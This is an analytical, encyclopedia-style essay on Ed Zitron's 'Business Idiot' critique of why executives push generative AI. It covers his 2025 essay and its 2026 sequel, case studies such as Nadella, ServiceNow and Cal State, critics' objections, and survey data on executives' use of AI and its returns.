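# The "Business Idiot": Ed Zitron's account of why managers push AI

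## The essay of May 2025 and its argument

"Business Idiot" is Ed Zitron's term for a manager or executive who rose by impressing superiors and who does not understand the work, the product or the customer. Zitron, an English critic of the technology industry, introduced it on 21 May 2025 in a newsletter essay of some 13,000 words, *The Era Of The Business Idiot*. He wanted to explain why companies were putting generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code on request) into nearly everything they sold, although in his view customers disliked it and it did not really work. He argued that the people who make such decisions are badly placed to notice these problems because they know too little about the jobs below them to tell whether a machine is doing those jobs or only imitating them.

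Zitron also holds that the AI boom is a bubble, meaning that spending on AI far exceeds what the technology will ever earn. This is separate from his claim about managers, because ignorant managers might adopt a technology that turns out to be profitable, and well-informed ones might still overpay for it.

Zitron came to this subject through public relations. He started as a journalist on a British video games magazine, became a publicist, and founded EZPR in 2013. Scientific American's author note to his *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* calls EZPR a "tech and business public-relations agency". He has written the newsletter Where's Your Ed At since 2020 and hosts the podcast Better Offline. In a profile excerpted in Roush's *The tech blogger who doesn't hold back* (2025), Tabby Kinder of the Financial Times reported that he had more than 75,000 subscribers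 and used the Business Idiot essay as her example of his "sneering manifestos". In January 2026, Rose's *Ed Zitron on big tech, backlash, boom and bust* (2026) called him "something of a cult figure" and said he was no longer the outsider he had been. Because Zitron earns his living by getting companies into the press, he knows how flattering profiles come about and is part of the trade that produces them.

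### The Rot Economy and shareholder supremacy

Most of the theory comes from essays that Zitron had already published. The Rot Economy is his 2023 name for an economy in which companies degrade their products to show investors constant growth. In *The Rot Economy*, he complained that investors no longer asked whether a business was good, only whether it was growing. One of his cases was Meta, the owner of Facebook. Its shares sank while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spent heavily on a virtual world called the metaverse. Then Zuckerberg fired 11,000 people and promised a "year of efficiency", and the shares rose by a double-digit percentage, although the metaverse division had lost $13.7 billion. Zitron wrote that companies want businesses that "semiotically align" with what investors believe to be good, meaning that they want to look like good businesses. He applies the same idea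 to a person in his account of the Business Idiot.

Shareholder supremacy is the doctrine that a company exists to raise the value of its shares. Zitron's 2024 essay *The Shareholder Supremacy* begins its history of the doctrine with Dodge v. Ford, a Michigan lawsuit. Minority shareholders sued over Henry Ford's plan to cut dividends and spend the company's surplus on new plants. The court ordered the company to pay a dividend and remarked that a corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Zitron's main villain is Jack Welch, who became chief executive of General Electric in 1981. Welch had joined the company as a chemical engineer but moved into management after about a year. As chief executive, he laid off more than 72,000 people in two years, made senior managers rank their subordinates and fire the bottom tenth, and let the lending arm grow into what his critic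 David Gelles called a giant unregulated bank. The company's market value rose from $14 billion to $400 billion. The 2025 essay adds the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1970 that an executive who spends company money on social responsibility is in effect taxing the shareholders.

The legal part of this history is shaky, as Zitron partly admits when he notes that the court's remark was obiter dicta, an aside with no binding force. Rhee (2023), in *The Neoliberal Corporate Purpose of Dodge v. Ford and Shareholder Primacy*, calls it "mythmaking" to claim that shareholder primacy has always guided modern corporate law. Zitron's argument survives this criticism because it requires only that managers from Welch's time onward behaved as if the doctrine bound them. The writer Cory Doctorow raises a more serious objection. Doctorow (2024), in *There's no such thing as "shareholder supremacy"*,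 treats the duty to shareholders as an excuse that executives give for whatever they already wanted to do. If he is right, the explanation for managers' behavior has to come from the managers themselves rather than from shareholder pressure.

In September 2023 Zitron proposed in Business Insider that AI should replace chief executives, a suggestion that AlterNet's *Start at the top* took up with some sympathy. He was joking, but to make a point about how vague the role had become. He told Gizmodo that when Harvard researchers looked into what chief executives do, the answers were things like "people", "meetings" and "strategy". He wanted "working CEOs" who do some of the firm's ordinary labour, though he called the chance that any company would follow his advice "extremely low". In the same interview he made an argument that he later used in the May 2025 essay, that executives who are remote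 from production see only what goes into the pipeline, what comes out and how fast, and so base their decisions on cost, output and speed.

### The occasion: Satya Nadella's Copilot

On 15 May 2025 Bloomberg published a profile of Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which sells an AI assistant called Copilot. The reporters wrote that Nadella likes podcasts, but instead of listening to them he loads the transcripts into Copilot and discusses them with its voice assistant on his way to work. He also uses Copilot to summarise his messages, and at least ten custom agents to help with meeting preparation, research and other tasks. He jokingly called himself "an email typist".

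Six days later, Zitron opened his essay by calling Nadella "either a liar or a specific kind of idiot". He objected that none of these tasks requires AI. In his view, people can read their own messages, a well-written email needs no summary, and someone who hands over his research cannot care much about what it contains. He added that Microsoft's board should fire Nadella if he really lives like this.

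Only the second half of that verdict supports Zitron's theory. A chief executive who invents a daily routine to advertise his product knows what he is selling and to whom, so he is not a Business Idiot in Zitron's sense. Zitron himself was "deeply unconvinced" that Nadella runs his life this way.

He also passed over much of the profile. According to PYMNTS's *Microsoft's Nadella*, the Bloomberg reporters found that Microsoft's salespeople had stopped praising AI in general terms and instead sold Copilot for dull jobs such as reconciling bank invoices. Nestlé used it to translate and to compare contracts, and its chief information officer estimated that saving an employee ten minutes a day would pay for the subscription. These accounts come from satisfied executives in a profile of the seller, so they are little evidence of what staff think. But they are specific, and Zitron had complained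 that nobody would be specific. Nadella's career also does not fit Zitron's description of a Business Idiot especially well. He ran parts of Microsoft's cloud business for three years before he took the top job in 2014, according to an extract from the profile that OODA Loop reprinted. Holmes, Woo and Efrati later reported in *Microsoft's Nadella Pressures Deputies to Accelerate Copilot Improvements* that he had delegated some of his duties and become the company's "most influential product manager".

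### The argument in order

Zitron does not set out his argument step by step. It surfaces between attacks on named executives and a long excursion on British housing, water and gas. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Shareholder supremacy rewards growth over good products.
2. Firms under that pressure promote people who look like managers, whatever they are able to do.
3. Each promotion takes these people further from the work and the customer, and gives them more power over both.
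4. They sell products to others like themselves, so a product need only resemble a solution.
5. Generative AI, which imitates work, appeals to such people more than anything before it, and when their enthusiasms fail they rarely lose their positions.

Zitron supports his claim about promotion with examples but no figures. David Zaslav, a lawyer and a friend of Welch, came to run Warner Bros. Carly Fiorina, whom Zitron calls "an MBA by trade", came to run Hewlett-Packard, which he says then stopped innovating. He thinks no better of her three successors. These examples do not show that firms select for appearance, because Zitron does not compare these executives with those who rose through engineering or the shop floor. The claim also does not cover founders such as Zuckerberg, one of the essay's chief villains, because they were not promoted into their jobs.

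The claim about managers' distance from the work is more plausible and needs less proof. A manager of managers hears about the work third-hand, and Zitron compares the result to a game of telephone in which "vibes beget further vibes". His modest remedy is for managers to occasionally work on the line or call a customer, or at least watch someone else do it.

Distance then affects what companies sell. At a large firm, the person who buys software is often not the person who will use it, so the seller has to please a buyer who judges it by its description. Zitron's example is Agentforce, a customer-service chatbot that Salesforce sold at $2 a conversation. He quotes the technology publication The Information, which reported that it gave some customers incorrect answers when they tested it. Zitron argues that technology chiefs buy such products anyway because their chief executives have told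 them to "put AI in everything now".

Zitron says generative AI does so well in this market because it "does an impression of somebody doing a job", which he says is also how most executives and middle managers operate. His better example is Deep Research, an OpenAI product that writes research reports on request. A person who researches a subject learns enough in the process to reach their own conclusion, but someone who has only ever received the finished report will not notice that this learning is missing.

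Zitron argues last that executives fail with impunity, and his example is again Nadella. In a 2021 keynote Nadella said that he could not overstate the breakthrough of the metaverse. In 2023 Microsoft dismissed its whole industrial metaverse team and shut AltspaceVR, a virtual-reality service it had bought six years earlier, and in 2024 it discontinued its HoloLens 2 headset. "Absolutely nothing happened to him", Zitron writes. But Microsoft was worth over $3 trillion by the time of the essay, and a board may reasonably forgive one bad bet by a chief executive with that record. Zitron would answer that this is his complaint, since shareholders tolerate any amount of idiocy while the shares go up. He also grants that boards are firing more chief executives than ever, but he is angry that those fired leave with a payoff and walk into another job. That is much less protection than the "near-invulnerability"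 he claims they have.

### Bill McDermott and "AI, AI, AI, AI, AI"

The essay's most detailed example is Bill McDermott, chief executive of ServiceNow. Zitron says that nobody really knows what the company does, but The Information, whose reporting on McDermott he draws on, explains that it makes software for resolving issues in back-office departments such as IT, finance and HR. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, McDermott and his executives played with it around a boardroom table, and he quickly made up his mind. Tzitzon, the company's vice chair, recalled him ordering that everything anyone did from then on be "AI, AI, AI, AI, AI".

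Growth comes first in McDermott's case, as Zitron's theory requires. The Information reported that he had tied a substantial part of ServiceNow's growth to AI. His later career also fits the theory. Stratechery's *An Interview with ServiceNow Chairman and CEO Bill McDermott* traces it through senior posts at Xerox, Gartner, Siebel Systems and SAP. His start in business fits less well, because he bought a Long Island delicatessen at 16, and few businesses put their owner closer to the customer. *How Bill McDermott's 'underdog desire' drives ServiceNow* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2025) reports that he still credits the "underdog desire" that made him buy it.

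Zitron argues that McDermott has lost touch with the work, and quotes him on sales teams as evidence. McDermott describes a manager with twelve people, two of whom do so well that the team reaches 110% of plan. McDermott is still unhappy, and asks, "What did the other 10 do?" Zitron calls this "complete nonsense" and asks what 110% of plan could mean. He has mistaken jargon for nonsense, since the phrase means that the team beat its target by 10%. McDermott's point is that two stars can hide ten people who sold little, which is a sensible worry for the head of a sales organisation.

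Zitron's argument about customers is stronger. In March 2025 McDermott spent a week in New York with clients, including the heads of banks and a sports league, who told him they had no idea where to start with AI. After landing in San Jose, he held a fifteen-minute call in which he gave his lieutenants a couple of weeks to set up a consulting service to guide such clients, because he wanted to talk about it at a conference for 25,000 people in Las Vegas. McDermott does listen to customers, but they are other bosses, and when they could not say what they wanted AI for, he took this as demand for help with buying it. He has also asked his salespeople to talk about things like "business transformation" instead of bots and databases.

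This is close to what Zitron's fourth step predicts, and McDermott has described the market similarly. In CRN's *ServiceNow And GenAI*, he said that 80 percent of chief executives think generative AI will disrupt their industry, and that many companies were taking money out of their research budgets to pay for it. He added, "So we're selling into a tailwind." The tailwind is what other chief executives believe. Fear also helps sales, and as early as October 2023 McDermott was warning that no risk is greater than being second, according to Gordon and Murray (2023) in *ServiceNow CEO Bill McDermott says there's no bigger risk...*.

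The essay omits that ServiceNow later measured the results. After four months, Fortune (2024) reported, generative AI was doing the work of 50 full-time employees on an annualised basis, software engineers performed 5% to 8% better, and 10% less work reached the customer support centre. These figures come from a company that sells AI, and the gains are not large. Still, a firm that measures a 5% gain is not chasing a shiny object. Even Tzitzon, who remembered the boardroom order, has complained in Constellation Research's *ServiceNow's Tzitzon on AI's pace, teams and being multi-dimensional* that people treat AI as "the answer to everything" before they know what they are asking.

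McDermott told Yahoo Finance in 2022 that the metaverse was "real" and that ServiceNow could help a business "create an e-mall" there. Zitron looked for a product that did this and found none. McDermott still had his job in May 2026, after ServiceNow's shares had fallen 39%. *Why CEO Bill McDermott says ServiceNow's 39% stock crash is Saaspocalypse 'nonsense'* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he dismissed the fall as "nonsense" and predicted that AI would make ServiceNow a trillion-dollar company. That he kept his job fits Zitron's account, but the reason for the fall does not fit it well. "Saaspocalypse" is the market's nickname for the fear that AI will replace the software such companies rent out, so investors who sold for that reason were worried that AI could do too much.

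### Cal State's ChatGPT contract

Zitron's second example of an institution is California State University, a public system with 23 campuses. Its chancellor, Mildred García, bought ChatGPT for students and staff without competitive bids, and promised it would "elevate" students' education "across all fields of study". Zitron calls this promise "a nonsensical series of words" to justify a $16.9 million-a-year contract.

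The yearly figure is wrong. Public records that LAist obtained show that Cal State paid roughly $1.9 million for 40,000 users in the first half of 2025 and another $15 million for 500,000 users over the next twelve months, a total of $16.9 million for eighteen months. The second period was cheap, at about $30 per user, and LAist found that Cal State paid a much better rate than other universities.

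The deal's structure fits Zitron's theory better than its price does, because an administrator bought the product for other people to use. When García announced the partnership, she emphasized its size, saying that no other university system was doing anything like it, "not at this scale". Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) repeated the remark when the contract came up for renewal. Faculty members petitioned the leadership to cancel in January 2026, Local News Matters (2026) reported, but in May the leadership renewed for three years at $13 million a year. By then roughly 47% of students and staff had activated their accounts, according to The Poly Post's *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (2026). That is less than half of the people Cal State paid for, but it is still hundreds of thousands of users, which counts against Zitron's premise that customers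 do not want the product.

### How far the label reaches

Chief executives are the most visible Business Idiots, but Zitron also counts the tenured professor whom students wish dead, the administrator who opens and closes a laptop, the consultant who has many reasons to charge but no measure of success, and the investor who backs founders who look and sound like him. He includes politicians too, writing that Margaret Thatcher "didn't understand how things worked" and that her faith in markets left Britain with sewage in its rivers and too little gas in storage. Some of his harshest criticism is of editors and reporters, because they covered the post-pandemic return to the office by asking executives about remote work and ignoring the people who did the work. Zitron says his subject is "far, far bigger" than "bullshit jobs", the anthropologist David Graeber's term for work that even the worker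 thinks is pointless.

The label "Business Idiot" is so broad that it can fit almost any evidence. The popularity of ChatGPT ought to count against the claim that only out-of-touch managers want generative AI, but Zitron says everybody tried it because a media controlled by Business Idiots talked about it constantly. He therefore treats users' rejection of AI as evidence that managers are out of touch, and their adoption of it as evidence that managers control the press. It is hard to think of a fact about users that would count against his account. He also discounts managers' own objections, telling those who say the description does not fit them to ask someone who will not confirm their biases.

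In a much more careful passage, Zitron writes, "I'm not even saying that there's no returns", nor does he claim that language models do nothing or have no possible commercial use. His objection is that "They just don't do enough." This is hard to reconcile with his statement elsewhere in the essay that generative AI "doesn't really work", but it is the better version of his view because a tool's returns can be measured. He supports it with an IBM survey of chief executives, Johnson & Johnson's review of its own AI projects, and the small revenues of AI companies at the time. This evidence concerns the products on sale in the spring of 2025, but his argument about how managers choose them does not depend on the date.

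## How the term spread, and what other critics made of it

Readers on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, argued about the essay the day it appeared, and a stored copy of their thread has 122 comments. Eight days later, ArnoldIT's *It Takes a Village Idiot to Run an AI Outfit* (2025) praised the essay but questioned whether "idiot" was the right word. In August, the magazine Desert Companion (2025) listed "the business idiot" among the subjects of an interview with Zitron. In September, Kinder wrote in the Financial Times profile that Roush excerpted that Zitron thought "greedy fools" were running modern companies. This shows that the essay had readers, but it is weak evidence that the phrase came into general use. Writers who made a similar argument in 2026 mostly used their own terms.

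### Objections to the concept

One Hacker News commenter, who liked Zitron's manner, rejected his claim that executives rise on "vibes" instead of anything measurable. The commenter wrote that Nadella is measured very precisely, by quarterly profit, and that "he makes number go up". Another replied that profit used to come from being good at something but no longer does, so executives like Nadella are the product of an economy with skewed incentives. A third doubted that Nadella deserved the credit, and pointed to Microsoft's entrenched position and the years of near-zero interest rates.

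The second commenter's reply preserves Zitron's conclusion but changes his argument. A board that promotes whoever raises profits is choosing people by a measurable result, and looking like a manager is at most a way to achieve it. The reply also needs evidence that making money has become disconnected from useful work. The commenter gave none and admitted to possible confirmation bias.

The longest argument in the thread was about Milton Friedman. Zitron had quoted a passage from Friedman's 1962 book *Capitalism and Freedom* about a grocery store in a neighborhood whose residents dislike being served by Black clerks. Friedman reasons that if a law makes the owner hire a qualified Black applicant, the store will lose trade and may close, so the law harms an owner who was perhaps only acting on his customers' tastes. A commenter called ch4s3 accused Zitron of cutting the passage short to make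 Friedman look racist. In the same chapter, Friedman says that he deplores the "prejudice and narrowness of outlook" of people who discriminate. According to ch4s3, Friedman expected people to integrate voluntarily once governments stopped enforcing segregation, because refusing to trade with someone costs money. Another commenter replied that Zitron never called Friedman a racist, but said that he would let businesses discriminate, which the context does not change.

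Each side is right about a different sentence. Zitron fairly says that Friedman wanted companies to be free to discriminate. But he also writes that Friedman "makes a moral case for discrimination" because he ranks shareholder value above racial equality, which is misleading without the context. Friedman condemned discrimination, but opposed banning it by law because he valued freedom of contract. One can still think his reasoning poor. A commenter who withdrew the charge of racism pointed out that a law binding every store puts no single owner at a disadvantage, since prejudiced customers have nowhere else to go. The grocer in Friedman's example has no shareholders, so the passage does little to connect Friedman with the modern executive. Friedman's 1970 essay, which Zitron also cites, connects them much better.

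One commenter called this sort of quotation typical of Zitron. Luu has since also criticized his forecasts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, as has Pixel Envy in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*

The blogger Doug Belshaw makes a more basic objection in *Our society is in the thrall of dumb management*. He agrees with most of what Zitron describes but thinks the label turns a structural problem into a type of person. He suggests that people find it hard to think about systems, so Zitron gives them somebody to blame, and the argument loses its nuance. He also doesn't think the argument is new. He thinks a reader in the 1960s would have recognized these managers, and he notes that Guy Debord, one of the radical artists and theorists known as the situationists, was writing about a society of appearances decades ago.

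Belshaw thinks policy is what has changed since then, which is why he prefers to read Cory Doctorow. He argues that executives who fail keep finding new posts because companies have captured their regulators and governments rarely punish white-collar crime. Zitron's explanation is instead that executives survive because other Business Idiots judge them. Belshaw's account also leads to a different remedy. If he is right, sending managers to work on the line now and then will change little, because they will come back to the same incentives.

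Zitron does write at length about structure, including shareholder doctrine and Thatcher's privatizations, but he offers no remedy on the same scale, and Belshaw ends by asking what kind of world Zitron stands for. Belshaw does not object to the technology itself. In an earlier post, *Anti-AI hyperbole*, he said that he used GPT-4 every day and that he did not believe Zitron's claim to know nobody who used ChatGPT. Doctorow (2026) called Zitron "a fantastic journalist".

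Graeber classified jobs as "bullshit" according to what the people doing them thought, whereas Zitron's term describes people who have power over the work of others. A receptionist at a desk where nobody ever calls may have a bullshit job, know it, and do no harm. Business Idiots think their own jobs are important, but their subordinates disagree. A manager who supervises people who need no supervision could fit both ideas, though Graeber's would still depend on whether the manager privately agrees that the job is pointless. Pollsters can therefore test Graeber's claim by asking workers about their own jobs, but they cannot count Business Idiots that way, because people who do not understand the work are unlikely to know that they do not.

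### The sequel of 2026

Zitron used the term again in *Revenge of The Business Idiot*, published on his own site. The essay is undated, but it quotes a late May 2026 post by Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the content-management company Box, so it appeared then or later. The hedge fund manager Doug Kass reproduced the essay's opening in *Recommended Reading*, an entry in his market diary, but added no opinion of his own.

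The sequel repeats that generative AI appeals to managers because it imitates work. Its main addition is that AI never refuses them. An engineer will say that a project can't be done with the time or staff available, whereas a chatbot says "of course, right away!" and produces something. In the sequel's invented scene, an executive has a coding tool build a rough prototype and waves it at the engineer who said no. The mechanism is plausible, and it fills a gap in the 2025 argument, in which Zitron had said that managers hear about the work third-hand. If they stop listening to the people who object, they lose one of the few ways they would learn that something is difficult.

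He also writes much more about money. AI companies charge businesses by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Uber ranked its heaviest AI users on a leaderboard and spent its whole AI budget for the year in four months. Andrew Macdonald, its chief operating officer, then said that it was very hard to connect this usage with more useful features for customers. Zitron believes that nearly every company is in the same position, and he asks for one that spends millions on tokens and can show a clear return. The leaderboard is a good example of what he means, since it rewards waste. Macdonald is a weaker example, because he is a senior executive who looked for the return, did not find it and said so in an interview.

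Zitron's best new evidence concerns products that only resemble solutions. He quotes a Bloomberg report on a Salesforce video that shows University of Chicago hospital patients refilling prescriptions and booking appointments through Agentforce. Little of this was live, and patients who called still got a keypad menu and a human scheduler.

Zitron now applies the label to lenders as well. He says that the investment firm Blue Owl agreed to invest up to $10 billion in a data center in Abilene, Texas, after one fifteen-minute conversation. But according to the account he quotes, Blue Owl also secured regular payments during construction and a guarantee that it wouldn't have to finish the building if the developer went bankrupt, which shows that it had thought about the deal. Zitron responds by calling the developer and Blue Owl's own investors the idiots instead, which leaves the label as hard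 to test as it was in 2025.

Zitron's concessions have become a little more explicit. He does not think that language models "as a tool, are a grift", and he accepts that people use them to search or to write short scripts, but he calls the real uses minuscule compared with the promises. He also writes that people who side with the Business Idiots by using and supporting the models are "the enemy". Belshaw's complaint that Zitron turns a system into a set of villains applies more strongly here than it did to the first essay.

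### Distance from the work and "AI psychosis"

Levie's criticism is much narrower. He uses "AI psychosis" as an informal phrase, not a medical diagnosis, for leaders whose enthusiasm for AI has outrun the evidence. He wrote that chief executives are especially prone to it because they are "sufficiently distant from the last mile of work". They try AI and see what he calls the happy path, where everything goes right. An executive who generates a product prototype does not have to review and fix the code before customers use it. One who generates a contract does not have to check its terms before it goes to the other side, or connect the system to all the company's past contracts.

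This is the third step of Zitron's argument, that promotion takes managers away from the work, but Levie does not make Zitron's claims about shareholders or how people win promotion. He does not call anyone a Business Idiot, and he clearly accepts that the tools are useful, since he is describing the work needed to get value from them. He advises other chief executives to use AI "a *ton*" until they appreciate both its benefits and the labor involved. Zitron quotes the sentence about distance but leaves out this advice. One might have expected Zitron to be warier of Levie, because a commenter in the thread on his first essay had identified Levie as the unnamed chief executive whom Zitron accused of talking "specious nonsense about AI".

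Fortune's headline connected the post with layoffs, which Levie had not mentioned. Angelo (2026), in *Sweeping Silicon Valley layoffs are proof that tech CEOs are suffering from 'AI psychosis'*, supported Levie with a survey by the AI company Rev, in which heavy users encountered three times as many hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as other users. This fits the idea that people close to the work see more of the faults, but people who use a tool more will encounter more of its errors whatever their place in the company.

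Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, discussed the post in June in *CEOs Who Think AI Replaces Their Employees Are Just Bad CEOs* (2026). He reported that in three months people had forwarded him four examples of chief executives "losing" their minds over AI, mostly emails telling all staff to start using it at once or look for another job. He thinks Levie's explanation is right but hates the phrase "AI psychosis", which he calls misleading, and uses "a bad CEO" instead.

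Masnick adds that executives fail to see how much of their staff's work goes into things such as security, legal compliance and accessibility. Nobody notices these in a prototype, but a public product needs them. When an executive builds something with an AI agent and concludes that he needs fewer people, Masnick likens this to a cargo cult, which copies the outward form of an activity and expects its results. Yet he considers the tools "powerful and important" when people choose to use them and learn to use them well. He objects to forcing people to use AI, and thinks that nobody who is forced will learn to use it properly. So one can accept the argument about distance and still reject Zitron's view that the products do too little.

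The consultant Nik Suresh is closer to Zitron on that point. In *AI Mania Is Eviscerating Global Decision-Making* (2026), published on his blog Ludicity, he says that every AI project his team had observed in a year and a half was failing. Some of the reasons he gives have little to do with AI. Companies run software projects badly in general, he says, and an internal chatbot cannot answer questions about things that nobody wrote down. He allows that AI may speed up particular tasks, and that live transcription at medical appointments may be an exception. A consultant's clients are not a fair sample of companies, and Suresh publishes no list of the projects, so his 0% success rate is weak evidence of how often AI projects fail overall.

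Suresh is a better witness to what executives say. One wrote a technical strategy centered entirely on AI for an organization with more than $2 billion in revenue, then admitted to never having used ChatGPT or any other AI tool. Others announced that AI was changing everything, then conceded moments later that their organization did not use it. Levie's advice might help these people, who have not even seen AI when it works smoothly. But Suresh also says that large firms increasingly expect anyone who wants to advance or keep a job to profess this belief in AI, and that some people admitted to him that they were pretending. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a leader believes in AI too much or is professing belief to protect a career.

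Suresh calls all this "mania" and "psychosis". Zitron interviewed him about the essay on his podcast on 29 July 2026. StationLM's *Better Offline*, a summary of the episode, lists among its themes that the buyers of business software are not its users, which Zitron had argued in 2025. This shows a shared interest, but not who influenced whom. It is clearer that Zitron borrowed from Levie.

In October 2026 the phrase turned up at Proton, the Swiss encrypted-email company. Cox (2026), in *Manifestos, Fear, and ‘Loser Thinking’*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, quoted a worker there saying "The CEO is in full AI psychosis". When an employee asked for a few days to test new code for security holes before release, the chief executive, Andy Yen, called this "loser thinking" and told staff to use AI more. Proton had installed software to track how much AI code its workers produced,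 and planned to interview them again about their use of AI, with their jobs apparently at stake. The eight current employees and one former employee Cox spoke to may well have been among the unhappiest, but he also had internal messages and recordings, and Proton did not dispute his account.

Yen cancelled the interviews the day after the report appeared. Cox (2026), in *Proton’s CEO Cancels AI ‘Re-Interviews’*, reports that Yen admitted a "communication failure", promised that nobody would lose a job because of AI, and said that he would keep pushing. According to one employee, the company still planned to measure the same things in performance reviews.

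Yen does not fit Zitron's account well. He is a former particle physicist at CERN who co-founded Proton, so he did not get his position by impressing superiors. Proton does face pressure to grow, and according to an internal document it would miss its revenue target "due to insufficient velocity". But Cox says a foundation owns the company, while one employee believed Yen holds most of the shares. In either case, outside shareholders can hardly be dictating his decisions. The security dispute was also about time for testing, not whether AI can write good code.

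Levie's explanation fits Yen better, though AI may not be the cause of the trouble. In May, after years of work, Proton's engineers released encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. It did not yet cover old emails, and the company said so. Yen told the engineers to "get it fixed", and when they explained why they could not do so immediately, he called the whole thing stupid.

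## Whether executives adopt AI without understanding it

Zitron's main statistical evidence for this claim comes from a survey IBM published two weeks before his essay. IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics questioned 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries between February and April 2025. IBM (2025) reported that only 25% of their AI initiatives had delivered the expected return on investment, and only 16% had spread across the whole company. Of the chief executives, 64% acknowledged that "the risk of falling behind" drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand what those technologies are worth. Half said the pace of recent investment had left them with disconnected, piecemeal technology. Zitron commented that it was "almost as if they don't know what they're doing".

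The 64% figure is the most direct admission here, but the question was about "some technologies", not AI alone. Zitron also left out the rest of IBM's sentence, which says that only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow". He also omitted that 65% said they were choosing uses of AI by their ROI and that 68% claimed clear metrics for the return on innovation. Since 64% and 68% total 132%, at least 32% of the chief executives must have both admitted to hasty investment and claimed good metrics. Both can be true, because a company can measure the return on something it bought in a hurry. Still, few chief executives will tell a pollster that they have no metrics, so I would trust the embarrassing answers more than the flattering ones.

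IBM also has a commercial interest in AI adoption. In the study's foreword, its vice chairman, Gary Cohn, wrote that leaders who are not using AI are making "a conscious business decision not to compete". That statement appeals to the same fear that the survey measured.

Zitron also cites figures from Johnson & Johnson. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that 10 to 15% of the company's uses of generative AI produced about 80% of the value, and that it was cutting back to the best ones. Zitron then pointed to the business degrees and marketing careers of its recent chief executives. But according to PYMNTS's *Johnson & Johnson*, the company had encouraged employees to experiment for about three years, and they had pursued nearly 900 uses, so at least some of the weak ideas came from staff. Jim Swanson, the chief information officer, told Chandna in *Gen AI Present and Future* that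 the early pilots were "more focused on learning" and that a review group then picked the projects with the most impact. Swanson was defending his own program, but trying many things and dropping most of them is a normal way to learn what a new tool is good for.

A high failure rate need not mean foolish management. Suppose a company runs ten pilots that cost 1 each, and two return 8 each while the rest return nothing. The company gains 6 overall, although 80% of its pilots failed. If the two winners had returned only 4 each, it would have lost 2 with the same failure rate. Judging the managers therefore requires knowing how much the winners earned and how soon the company stopped paying for the losers, which neither IBM's figures nor Johnson & Johnson's include. IBM's 25% is even harder to interpret because it counts projects that met expectations, and a project can disappoint its sponsors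 and still pay for itself.

### What executives say about results, and how much they use AI

Better evidence appeared in February 2026 in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, revised in March. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks run three of the four panels. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone, confirm their identities and pay them nothing, which keeps out the impostors common in paid online surveys.

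About 69% of the firms used some kind of AI, but 89% of executives said it had had no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. The average gain was about 0.29%. More than 90% reported no effect on employment. The paper measures productivity as sales per employee, so time saved without an increase in sales would not show up. It also counts robotics and older kinds of machine learning as AI.

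These answers support Zitron's milder claim, that the tools "don't do enough", at least up to the end of 2025. They fit less well with his claim about managers, because someone who cannot tell whether a machine is doing a job or only imitating it should report excellent results, and most of these executives reported none. The executives may, however, be fooling themselves about the future. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, nearly five times the gain so far, though 60% still expected no effect.

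Yotzov and colleagues also found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI. If bad management were the main reason for adopting it, one would expect less productive firms to use it more, although productive firms can also better afford to experiment.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 750 finance executives similar questions and found some sign of wishful thinking. On average, the executives credited AI with raising labor productivity by 1.8% in 2025. The economists also calculated the gain from the changes in revenue and staffing that the same executives attributed to AI, and got about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and about 0.4% elsewhere. They think the gap probably exists because the revenue hasn't arrived yet, but overoptimism among the executives would also produce it.

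But more than 40% of these firms did not invest in AI in 2025, and the most common reason, which 42% gave, was that the technology was too immature. The median firm had revenue of $46 million and expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. The mean expected spending was $8.3 million, because a few very large companies spend far more than the rest. Zitron writes mostly about very large companies, and his description of executives who want AI in everything may fit them better than it fits business in general.

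Most executives use AI little or not at all. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 28% did not use it in a typical working week, 41% used it for up to an hour, and only 7% used it for more than five hours. The average was 1.5 hours, compared with about 1.8 hours for American employees. Chief executives used it more than finance chiefs did. In Britain, the only country with earlier figures, the share of executives who did not use AI fell from 45% in early 2025, shortly before Zitron wrote his essay, to about 25% by the end of the year. He therefore had better grounds for calling executives ignorant of AI then than he would have now.

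Company records point the same way. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 17 million messages from 1,764 organizations, six months after each had bought ChatGPT's business version. OpenAI employs or pays all five authors, but the study counted messages instead of relying on people's memory. Executives sent fewer messages than other active users in the same firm, while early-career workers sent eight or nine more a week than the average user. A short message may concern a large decision, but someone who uses AI for an hour a week has few chances to run into its mistakes, which is close to Levie's point about distance from the work.

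### Bosses and workers on the time AI saves

The most striking figures in Zitron's favor come from Section, a company that sells AI training and software. For *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026), Section surveyed 5,000 office workers at companies with at least 1,000 employees in the United States, Britain and Canada. Landymore, in *Workers Say AI Is Useless*, reported that 40% of non-managers said AI saved them no time, compared with 2% of executives. Nineteen percent of executives said it saved them more than 12 hours a week, compared with 2% of non-managers.

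The time savings are self-reported, and some executives' claims to save 12 hours a week are hard to believe, since the larger survey found only 7% of executives using AI for more than five. The executives in Section's survey, who all worked for large companies, did report heavier use, with 57% using AI daily. The gap may also have causes other than self-deception. Executives spend much of their time on messages and documents, which AI can summarize or draft. They may also have better tools, since Section found that people who manage nobody were the least likely to have clear access to an AI tool or training. That would be a management failure, but not the kind Zitron describes. Section has a commercial interest in the gap, because it sells software that measures how well a company's staff use AI.

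The consulting firm BCG, which also advises companies on AI, found a smaller difference a few months later. It surveyed 11,749 people for *AI at Work* (2026). Among regular users, 60% of leaders said they saved at least a workday a week, compared with 52% of managers and 42% of frontline employees, BCG's term for office workers with no managerial duties.

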